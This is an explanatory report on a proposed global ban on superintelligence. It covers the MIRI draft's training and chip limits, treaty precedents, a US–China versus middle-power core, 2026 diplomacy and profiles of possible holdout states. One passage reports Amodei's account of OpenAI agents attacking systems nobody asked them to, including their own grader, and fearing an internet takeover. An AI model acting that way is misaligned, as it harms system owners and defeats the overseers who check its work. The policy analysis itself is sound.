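# Holdout States and a Global Ban on Superintelligence

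## What the ban would forbid and why outsiders matter

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical artificial intelligence far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though many AI companies say they intend to. Several groups have proposed that states agree to ban its development and the steps that lead to it. No such ban exists as of December 2026. A state that accepted the ban would be a party to it, and every other state would be a non-party. A non-party that refused an invitation to join would be a holdout. Any such ban raises the question of what its parties could do about holdouts.

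People who want a ban mostly fear that humans would lose control of what they had built. A modern AI system's behaviour emerges from an automated process rather than from code that engineers write line by line, and nobody can tell from the result how the system will act in situations unlike those it has met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) warns that losing control could lead to human extinction, and adds that others might back a halt because of mass unemployment, war or misuse. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. It also cites a late 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a prohibition until the public supports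 building superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Experts differ widely on how likely catastrophe is.

### Training, chips and the MIRI draft

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. It usually begins with pre-training on huge collections of data and continues with post-training, which adapts the model to particular uses. Developers train models on AI chips, which are processors specialised for training and running AI models. The most advanced systems require thousands of these chips.

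Every proposal uses two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, roughly 10^15 operations per second. Dividing a run's total FLOP by the speed of a group of chips gives the time the run would take on those chips.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff argue that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Their November 2025 text is the fullest draft of a ban. It defines ASI as an AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, the ban also covers the activities that lead towards it.

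| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP on a model older than the agreement | Prohibited |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance notice, inspectors' approval and approved methods only |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Group of connected chips above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |
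| Research that advances towards ASI or makes the ban harder to verify | Controlled or prohibited |

The top limit is low by industry standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3×10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it low because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and they wanted a margin in case methods improved. They describe all the numbers as best guesses.

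The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. The largest unmonitored cluster, sixteen H100s running at a realistic but optimistic speed, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins. It would need about two years to reach 10^24, where training is prohibited, which is impractically slow. Such a cluster cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares it to that of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect almost no households.

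The proposal acknowledges that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argues that limits on computation alone would not hold for long. It uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, results that take 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and sixteen chips could produce them in a week. A December 2025 post on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* suggested that the yearly gain might be sixtyfold for developers catching up with existing capabilities, which would shorten the four years to little more than one. The draft restricts work on training methods for general-purpose AI, on more efficient AI chips and on ways to spread training across scattered machines. It allows narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, and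 the continued use of existing models.

No government has adopted the draft. According to the proposal, the political will for it does not yet exist, and a staged version could begin with transparency and confidence-building. The proposal would give authority to an executive council of the United States and China, at least at first. Another proposal would start with middle powers, which are states that have economic or diplomatic weight but are not superpowers.

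### Why a single outsider could matter

If ASI is as dangerous as the advocates think, its absence is what economists call a global public good. Every country would benefit whether or not it had helped, and one country's benefit would not reduce another's. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes AI safety in these terms and points to the usual problem with such goods, which is that each actor can benefit while leaving others to provide them.

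The damage a free-rider does depends on the type of public good, as the economist Scott Barrett explains in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a "summation" problem, in which only the total counts, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. A country that refuses to cut its emissions doesn't undo the others' cuts. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's later book on the subject, gives Monaco and Montenegro as examples of countries whose absence from a climate agreement would hardly matter.

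Eradicating a disease is a "weakest link" problem, because one country's failure can undo the work of all the rest. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, published in Resources, recounts that success depended on isolating that patient and vaccinating the people around him. The campaign cost about $100 million beyond ordinary disease control and saved about $1.35 billion a year, yet it came close to failing. For anyone drafting a ban, Barrett adds a warning that a treaty may be the wrong instrument for a weakest-link good, because treaties are voluntary and the good requires every country to take part.

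Barrett was not writing about AI. Putting ASI in the same class as smallpox assumes that a single ASI, built anywhere, would endanger people everywhere, and that no one could contain it or recover from the damage. It also assumes that the outsider in question could build one. A virus can persist in the poorest country on Earth, whereas ASI, if it is built with anything like present methods, would require chips, electricity and rare expertise. A state without them is closer to Monaco in the climate case, at least until better algorithms or smuggled hardware change its position. Anyone who thinks that ASI would be controllable, or that defences could keep up with it, has reason to reject the comparison altogether.

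Even under those assumptions, partial membership reduces the risk. Suppose that five projects outside the ban each independently had a 2% chance of producing ASI in any given year. The chance that at least one succeeded within ten years would be about 64%. If four of them stopped, it would fall to about 18%. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Every state that joins lowers the risk, which reaches zero only when no capable project remains. In a November 2025 post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argued that one reckless outside project could nullify the sacrifice of every party, but that a ban can work without complete adoption if the coalition controls the supply of chips and can disrupt projects it fails to prevent. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a halt by the leaders alone would not last. They thought an American pause would gain around six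 months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years.

Smallpox eradication gives some reason to hope that the last state outside a ban would want to join. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, since it too could then stop paying for vaccination. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made the case for a ban to a wide public, expect states to have a strong reason to join a ban on ASI too. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, argues that no state would refuse if its leaders understood the threat, because they do not want to die either.

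That depends entirely on what the leaders believe. The advocates concede on the same page that a government which saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might well take the gamble. The ban would make the gamble more attractive to such a government, because its strongest competitors would have dropped out. The advocates also point out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because it understands that nobody wins a nuclear war. But North Korea did build them, against the wishes of nearly every other state, and building ASI is the step the advocates fear.

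### The nuclear comparison

The MIRI draft is modeled most closely on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Under the NPT, states with nuclear weapons promise not to help others acquire them, and all parties keep access to peaceful nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues count 191 parties, which makes the treaty nearly universal. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Most observers still think there would be more nuclear states without the treaty.

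The world has lived with those four exceptions. A stored bomb harms nobody until a government uses it, and the fear of retaliation has so far kept governments from doing so. Advocates of a ban think ASI would allow no such interval between possession and disaster. Scher and colleagues compare a non-signatory's creation of a single ASI to "a mass thermonuclear exchange", rather than to the acquisition of a warhead. On that view, a ban with four exceptions would be a failure, even though the NPT's record is a success by the ordinary standards of arms control.

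The MIRI team nonetheless names NPT-level adherence as the minimum it hopes for. It can accept that level because its draft treaty also constrains states that don't join. Each party promises to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against ASI development in non-party states, and non-parties lose access to AI chips and the means of making them. By contrast, the first article of the NPT only obliges nuclear states not to help others obtain nuclear weapons.

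### What a non-party can do without building ASI

A state outside the ban could weaken it without trying to build ASI itself. The MIRI team's post is the main list of ways this could happen. Its arguments are based on incentives, and it gives no estimate of how large any of the effects would be. Some of the effects have closer historical parallels than others.

A non-party could serve as a refuge for forbidden work. A party could cheat by moving its research there, beyond the reach of routine inspection. The possibility alone would do harm, because each party would have to wonder whether its rivals were already doing this. Individual researchers could move there too. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a few well-chosen recruits could greatly help a small programme, and the parties' own safer projects would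 lose those people.

Research outside the ban would also gradually make the agreed limits unsafe, because each improvement in algorithms or chips shrinks the cluster that a dangerous training run requires. The MIRI team thinks that a rogue state with little computing power would need many years of such research to cancel the coalition's advantage. But a published algorithm would be available to every other non-party and to any party tempted to cheat. A non-party might also produce a model more capable than any available inside the coalition, and merely running that model could be dangerous.

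Commercial pressure works faster. Firms in non-party states would have no compliance costs and could undercut firms in party states. The undercut firms would then lobby their governments to stay out or leave. Barrett describes the same mechanism in pollution control, where countries that cut emissions raise costs for their own industry and production shifts to countries that do not. Firms in non-party states would also lobby their governments to stay out, since they could keep the profits from work close to what the ban forbids.

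Reluctance can then spread from one state to another, and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, gives some evidence of this. Barrett reports that the American refusal to ratify affected other countries' choices. Canada hesitated before joining, and Australia had declined to join when he wrote in 2006. Under a ban on ASI, early members would also have to pay for monitoring every non-member, when there were the most states to monitor and the fewest members to share the cost. The MIRI team expects this to burden small countries most, because the expense is large relative to their economies and their intelligence services are more limited to begin with.

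The most serious of these effects arises when an outside project looks close to success. Bioterrorism is also a weakest-link problem, and Barrett observed that countries which cannot rely on others to prevent an attack spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage to themselves, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. There may be no similar way to limit the damage from ASI. The MIRI team expects that parties with their own computing hardware might abandon the ban and join the race if they doubted that anyone could stop the outside project in time.

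## Choosing which states must be in from the start

Parties would stay in a ban only while they believed that somebody could stop an outside project. The core coalition, the group of states that must join from the start for the ban to work, therefore has to include states with that power or states that can win them over. The MIRI draft puts the United States and China in this group. A rival proposal from late 2025 would start with middle powers and assumes no help from either superpower at first. The two designs disagree about who has to move first but are compatible in substance, since the middle-power proposal would adopt rules on training and chips like those in the MIRI draft.

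### The United States and China first

Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because most frontier AI development takes place there. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months. That is too little time to leave China out of the core. A joint pause would gain perhaps a couple of years, which is roughly how long the core would have to bring in everyone else. These estimates measure only how soon a follower would reach the leaders' level, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long the step from there to ASI would take.

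The two governments would form an executive council that decides by consensus. Either could therefore block a budget, a change of policy or a challenge inspection, which one party demands because it suspects another. A quarrel over trade could paralyse the council. To reduce the harm from deadlock, the draft would let the head of the coalition's technical body change a limit immediately, for thirty days, if waiting posed a security risk. Each superpower would also keep using its own intelligence services to check the other's compliance.

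Every other party would have much less say. They could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them, and any amendment the council agreed on would take effect immediately. A company in France or India would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for a training run in the monitored range. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council makes the agreement easier to adjust because fewer states have to consent. They leave room for the council to grow, and suggest that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might get seats.

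That leverage lies at the chokepoints of chip production, where a few firms or states control a step and can deny it to others. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on them. The draft does not list Taiwan or the Netherlands as founding members, but both would have to join early, because a ban that began without them would not cover the means of making AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow, because few could resist the combined influence of the two superpowers.

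### The arrangement for Taiwan

Taiwan would be the hardest of these to include. Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory and objects when it joins treaties as a state. Scher and colleagues propose copying the way Taiwan takes part in nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a member of the NPT system, but it says the treaty's principles bind it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, has access to the island's facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. For the ban, Taiwan would make a similar declaration and accept routine and challenge inspections without becoming a party.

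The nuclear precedent is more complicated than the draft suggests. The government in Taipei ratified the NPT in 1970, and its status became a problem only when Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations the following year. Inspections continued, but Taiwan also kept running a secret weapons programme. The United States forced Taipei to give it up in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist defected. Taipei complied largely because it depended on American protection, and an arrangement for chips would probably depend on the same thing.

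It would also require more of Taiwan. China has no part in the nuclear agreement. Under the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors would have a say over larger training runs, and China would sit on the council that can cap the world's production of AI chips. Taiwan would be giving its main adversary influence over its most valuable industry. Many Taiwanese also believe the world's need for their chips helps protect them from invasion, so they would want to know what would replace that protection.

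### Middle powers first

The rival design starts from the weakness of middle powers. A country such as Japan, France or Brazil cannot win a race to ASI, and it cannot persuade a superpower to stop by asking alone. Its remaining option, which the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with one superpower and hope that the winner will respect its sovereignty. It loses that wager anyway if the winner cannot control the ASI it builds. The proposal is therefore for middle powers to act together against ASI development by anyone, including the superpowers.

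The proposed agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population. Until then, a government could sign to show others that it was willing, without provoking Washington or Beijing and without losing trade to restrictions that the group was still too small to make effective. After activation, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them, with heavier penalties for more dangerous work.

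The population condition is harder to meet than the economic one. The European Union, Japan and Britain together produce about a quarter of world output at market prices, but they have only about 8% of the world's people. Adding India, with nearly 18%, would be enough. Without India, they would need four or five more countries the size of Indonesia or Brazil. The clause would keep rich democracies from activating the agreement alone, which should help the agreement's legitimacy. It would also give a strong bargaining position to India, which has refused for more than fifty years to join the NPT because it considers the treaty discriminatory.

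Such a group might move a superpower by growing to a tipping point. Each new member enlarges the market that is partly closed to outsiders, which makes joining more attractive to the next state and refusing more expensive. At some size, the rivalry between the superpowers would give each a reason to join before the other. For example, if the coalition already produced a third of world output and China joined with about 17%, the United States would face a bloc that produced half. If the United States joined first, with about 26%, China would face a bloc that produced nearly 60%.

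The argument is much weaker for a coalition of the minimum size, because one with 20% of world output would have a smaller economy than the United States. It also depends on there being enough time for pressure to work. By the proposal's own account, a superpower that thought ASI was within reach might accept complete economic isolation for a chance at total victory. Diplomacy and trade would then no longer be enough.

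One objection is that Washington or Beijing could pressure members one at a time, threatening one government with tariffs and offering another a special deal, as a signal to the rest. To prevent this, the proposed treaty would fix in advance which activities trigger which countermeasures, and all members would apply them at the same time, so that no single country would stand out as the one to punish. The activation threshold gives similar protection early on, when a handful of members would be most exposed.

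This answers the objection better for trade than for defence. Members can share the cost of a tariff by compensating the country it hits, but they cannot easily replace American troops in Japan or South Korea. A superpower can also choose which member to target, whatever the treaty's timetable. The members that could contribute most to the coalition are often the most vulnerable to this kind of pressure.

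Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States instead, and to bargain with it, since it needs them to beat China. Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence and warns that the United States might then produce as much as 99% of world GDP. This strategy is close to the Vassal's Wager, except that the countries negotiate their terms before the race is over. A government that does not expect ASI to escape human control could reasonably prefer it. The middle-power coalition is the better choice mainly for governments that think the winner would lose control too, or would not keep its promises.

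### How many members are enough

The 20% rule is a minimum-participation clause, which means the treaty binds nobody until enough states have joined. This removes the fear of going first, since a state that ratifies early takes on no duties unless enough others join. Drafters have written such clauses in very different ways.

| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states | In force since 1970 |
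| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | 11 states that accounted for two-thirds of 1986 consumption of the listed chemicals | In force since 1989 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | Never in force |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 states, among them industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force since 2005 |
| Middle-power proposal on ASI (2025) | 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | Proposal only |

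The test-ban treaty shows the danger of naming too many states, because any of the 44 it names can keep it from taking effect. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified. A percentage threshold is easier to meet, since one country can take another's place, but it can still allow a single state to demand concessions. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the remaining countries could not reach the 55% threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

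A small core of required states has fewer vetoes to overcome and can act before the technology moves on. A larger core has a better claim to speak for everyone, which matters more for a ban on ASI than for most treaties because its members intend to constrain states that never agreed to it. The NPT's formula, which required ratification by three named governments and any forty other signatories, suits the MIRI design best. An equivalent clause for ASI would name the United States and China. Naming the chokepoint states as well would guarantee control of the chip supply from the first day, but would also let each of them hold up the whole ban.

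### The slowdown the companies called for

Events in the autumn of 2026 made a US–China core seem less remote than it had a year earlier. The first was an essay calling for slower progress, published on 12 September by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. The commitments were much narrower than the slowdown by leading companies that news coverage described.

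Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including the system that was grading their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought that even an extra year or two spent making models safe could greatly reduce the danger.

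Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas a ban on ASI would require halting them above a low limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed legal speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and wanted talks with China to go ahead while American export controls stayed in place.

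Karpf objected that Amodei's company was winning the race and was about to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. The companies' change of tone matters to a ban mainly through domestic politics, because a government that wanted restraint would meet less resistance from firms that had already asked for some. But the firms asked for a slower race that the United States would still lead, and the MIRI draft would have the United States give up that lead.

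### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 and 25 September. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel through which each government could tell the other about incidents. The name is misleading because Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement, and the Chinese one uses the term "AI Dialogue". Neither version mentions a limit on development. The governments also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises, ABC News (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

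Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

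The main result Bessent announced afterwards was that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no limit on training and does not report whether the dialogue had met. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

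### Whether a US–China core is in sight

Optimists can point out that arms control usually begins with steps this small. The staged plan of Scher and colleagues opens with a joint declaration by the two heads of state that rules out certain uses of AI. It then adds secure channels between senior officials, confidential disclosures about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. The promise about military decisions fits the first stage, and extends a 2024 understanding that covered only nuclear weapons. The incident channel fits the second, at least on paper. If officials do exchange testing methods, they will build up some of the skills and contacts inspectors would later need. Scher and colleagues also think political will could come quickly once leaders understood the danger. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading American laboratories were themselves asking for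 a slower pace.

Sceptics reply that everything agreed so far lets both sides keep building. The plan's third stage, in which the governments negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, has not begun. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. A ban raises this problem because it would allow the continued use of existing models, so Beijing could see it as preserving the American advantage. Washington, meanwhile, could see the ban as giving up a lead that would otherwise have grown.

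On the evidence up to early December 2026, the sceptics are right about the ban, because neither government has proposed one or accepted any limit that could grow into one. The optimists have a case about the longer run, because the leaders have four meetings planned in one year and a standing dialogue on AI, where they could raise a ban if their views change. Advance notice of training runs or a joint trial of chip monitoring would be a sign that their views had changed, while more talks about incidents alongside more chip controls would suggest that they had not.

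### The Soviet precedent

Two hostile powers can still police other states together. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the Geneva committee that negotiated the NPT, and in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the treaty. At the time, American soldiers were fighting a North Vietnamese army that Moscow supplied. The two governments could cooperate because each feared the spread of nuclear weapons, and Moscow feared a West German bomb above all. Agreement became possible once Washington gave up plans for a shared NATO nuclear force that would have included West Germany.

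Their cooperation went beyond drafting. After India's nuclear test in 1974, both helped found the group of supplier states that controls nuclear exports. In 1977 the Soviet Union warned the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a test site in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed the report, and pressure from several governments stopped the test. South Africa later built six bombs in secret, then dismantled them. The superpowers had less success with stronger states. When the United States approached the Soviet Union in 1963 about stopping China's nuclear programme, the Soviet leadership declined, and China tested a bomb the next year. France and China both stayed outside the NPT until 1992.

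The partnership has a serious weakness as a model for an ASI ban. Under the NPT, the superpowers tried to keep nuclear weapons from other states while keeping and enlarging their own arsenals. A ban on ASI would require the United States and China to give up ASI themselves as well as deny it to everyone else. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer parallel, because Washington and Moscow both renounced a whole class of weapons. But it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining.

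## Identifying likely holdouts and what each one has

If the United States and China agreed on a ban, they would next have to deal with about 190 other governments. Some would hesitate, for reasons too different for any single response to suit them all. Nobody has offered governments a ban on ASI, so none has refused one, and the states described here only illustrate the kinds of holdouts a coalition might face.

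### Why a state might refuse

Some governments would not believe that ASI is dangerous, or that anyone will build it soon. They would expect a ban to slow economic growth without preventing any harm. Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has argued that the Middle East fell behind because the Ottoman Empire banned the printing press in 1515. Evidence might persuade such a government, especially test results that its own experts could repeat. Threats would probably confirm its suspicion that the ban exists to keep other countries behind.

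Other governments might accept the danger and still hold out for a better deal. Forethought has suggested that middle powers ask the United States for terms including the same commercial access to frontier AI as American companies get and comparable access for their armed forces. Their leverage would be the threat to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. A US–China core would put the two rival buyers on the same side, which would remove most of that leverage and give these states more to resent.

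A state can stay out of a treaty whose aim it shares because it resents rule by two powers. Charles de Gaulle's government refused to sign the NPT, which it saw as an American and Soviet arrangement, but announced in 1968 that France would behave as if it had joined. The two-member council in the MIRI draft is open to the same objection.

A state in conflict with the United States or China might see the ban as a weapon against it, or see ASI as its only chance to escape a weaker position. The coalition would have the least to offer a government with this motive.

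A government may also support the ban but stay out because it could not enforce it. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling. If Malaysia's customs service missed that much trade, it could hardly guarantee that the country contained no forbidden cluster. Malaysia may also have had little wish to look, and the trade figures cannot show which explanation is right.

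### Where the computing is

A state's refusal matters much more if it could build superintelligence. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, mainly from customs records, that 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and 18% in all other countries combined. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so those other countries would have about three million.

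Training is even more concentrated. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* uses Epoch AI's list of notable models to show that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models. But even one per cent of the world total is about 170,000 H100-equivalents, more than ten thousand times the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

The country where a chip sits may not control it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts the inputs and activities in the AI supply chain that each country's companies supply and, separately, those that take place on its soil. Swiss companies supply nine and Switzerland hosts one, whereas Vietnamese companies supply one and Vietnam hosts four. The paper warns that neither kind of link proves government control. Customers can also use many clusters remotely (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*,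 2025). According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so a holdout's largest data centres might belong to firms already bound by the ban.

Counts of data centres are a poor guide to how many AI chips a country has. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, lists more data centres in Britain (523) than in China (449), as well as 251 in Russia and 153 in India. These include data centres of every kind, and most hold few AI chips or none.

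| State | AI chips on its soil | Electric power | People and laboratories | Warheads (2025 estimates) | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | No reliable figure | Ample | Strong scientists, many of them abroad; Sberbank, Yandex | About 4,300 | China, for about a third of trade |
| India | 1 GW campus planned for 2027 | Large, fast-growing grid | Many engineers; Sarvam | About 180 | US for exports, China for imports |
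| UAE | First 200 MW of a planned 5 GW campus built | Full campus would equal a quarter of current demand | Mostly foreign staff; G42 | None | US for chips and defence, China for trade |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 600,000 chips, mostly announced | Abundant oil, gas and sunlight | Humain | None | US for chips and defence, China for trade |
| France | Mistral cluster of 13,800 chips; 1 GW campus planned for 2028 | Exports about 90 TWh a year | Mistral | About 290 | US for chips, Europe for trade |
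| North Korea | No known large cluster | Under 3 GW on average | Skilled hackers; no known frontier laboratory | About 50 | China, for over 95% of trade |

### Russia

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In a February 2024 interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, he said that nobody could stop AI research, compared AI to nuclear weapons, and said he expected countries to negotiate rules once they recognised the threat. Taken at face value, his position is that a ban now would be too early, which leaves room for Russia to join later. But Russia was one of three states to vote against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024.

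Russia has plenty of electricity and a strong tradition in mathematics. It lacks chips because American export controls cover it, as ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* notes. A Russian minister estimated that about 100,000 IT workers left in 2022. But in late 2025 the state-controlled bank Sberbank published an open-weight model with about 700 billion parameters, so some of those who stayed know how to train large models. A bigger Russian project would probably need Chinese chips, so Beijing would have more influence over it than Washington would.

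### India

India has asked for a larger say in AI governance and has not rejected restraint. It signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm. France, the UAE and Saudi Arabia also signed, while Russia and North Korea did not take part. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance must also ensure access for all, especially in the Global South. Neither the declaration nor Modi's statement commits India to a limit on training.

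India's position could change faster than that of any other state in the table. The conglomerate Reliance Industries plans a one-gigawatt data centre in Gujarat, which Epoch AI estimated would hold the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks India fifth among countries as a place to build data centres, and calculates that it would rise to second if it finished projects a year sooner. Sarvam, India's best-known model developer, is still small. In February 2026 it presented a model with 105 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as the largest model from France's Mistral. India also has to import its advanced chips, and many of its best researchers work for American companies.

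### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states are much weaker in AI than published rankings suggest. *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (Combs, 2025) reports a ranking by an American data-centre company that placed them second and third in the world, and put China behind India. The ranking credited the UAE with 6.4 gigawatts of capacity, a figure that must include unbuilt campuses.

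The largest of these is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The state-backed company G42 leads the project with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of computing capacity, are complete and have entered commissioning. If filled with chips like those planned for Gujarat, the two buildings would hold about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At full size, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the country does now, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

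The UAE's interest in AI seems to be mainly commercial. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has described AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Gulf funds also have money at stake in the laboratories that a ban would stop. Regional funds were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). These commercial interests suggest the UAE would bargain. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition could offer to let the data centres keep earning money by running existing models under supervision.

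Saudi Arabia is further behind. Its state-backed company Humain has announced one of the largest programmes in the world, with up to 600,000 chips, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). Such announcements deserve caution because customers had put under 5% of the Nvidia Grace-Blackwell chips tracked by the index into service, and about 80% existed only as announced plans.

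The Saudi government has said little about restraint beyond signing the Bletchley Declaration. On nuclear weapons, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. He might likewise make his signature on an ASI ban depend on Iran's. Both Gulf states also rely on American protection, and the war with Iran that began in February 2026 made that reliance more obvious. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, still expects them to play a large part in AI.

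### France

France is the only state in the table with a laboratory close to the frontier. Mistral, based in Paris, released a trillion-parameter open-weight model in October 2026. Air Street Press reports that Mistral's new cluster near the capital came into service in mid-2026 with 13,800 Nvidia chips, or roughly 35,000 H100-equivalents. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe at about 5% of the world's AI computing and projects that France will own 37% of Europe's capacity by 2031. Electricity would not limit France, since its exports, mostly from nuclear plants, would be enough to run ten one-gigawatt campuses.

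The French government has supported international discussion of AI risk and resisted rules that might hurt Mistral. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding obligations for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, though it accepted the final law. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris summit in 2025 and used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in AI. It would be hard to persuade the government to accept a ban that froze French models some way behind American and Chinese ones.

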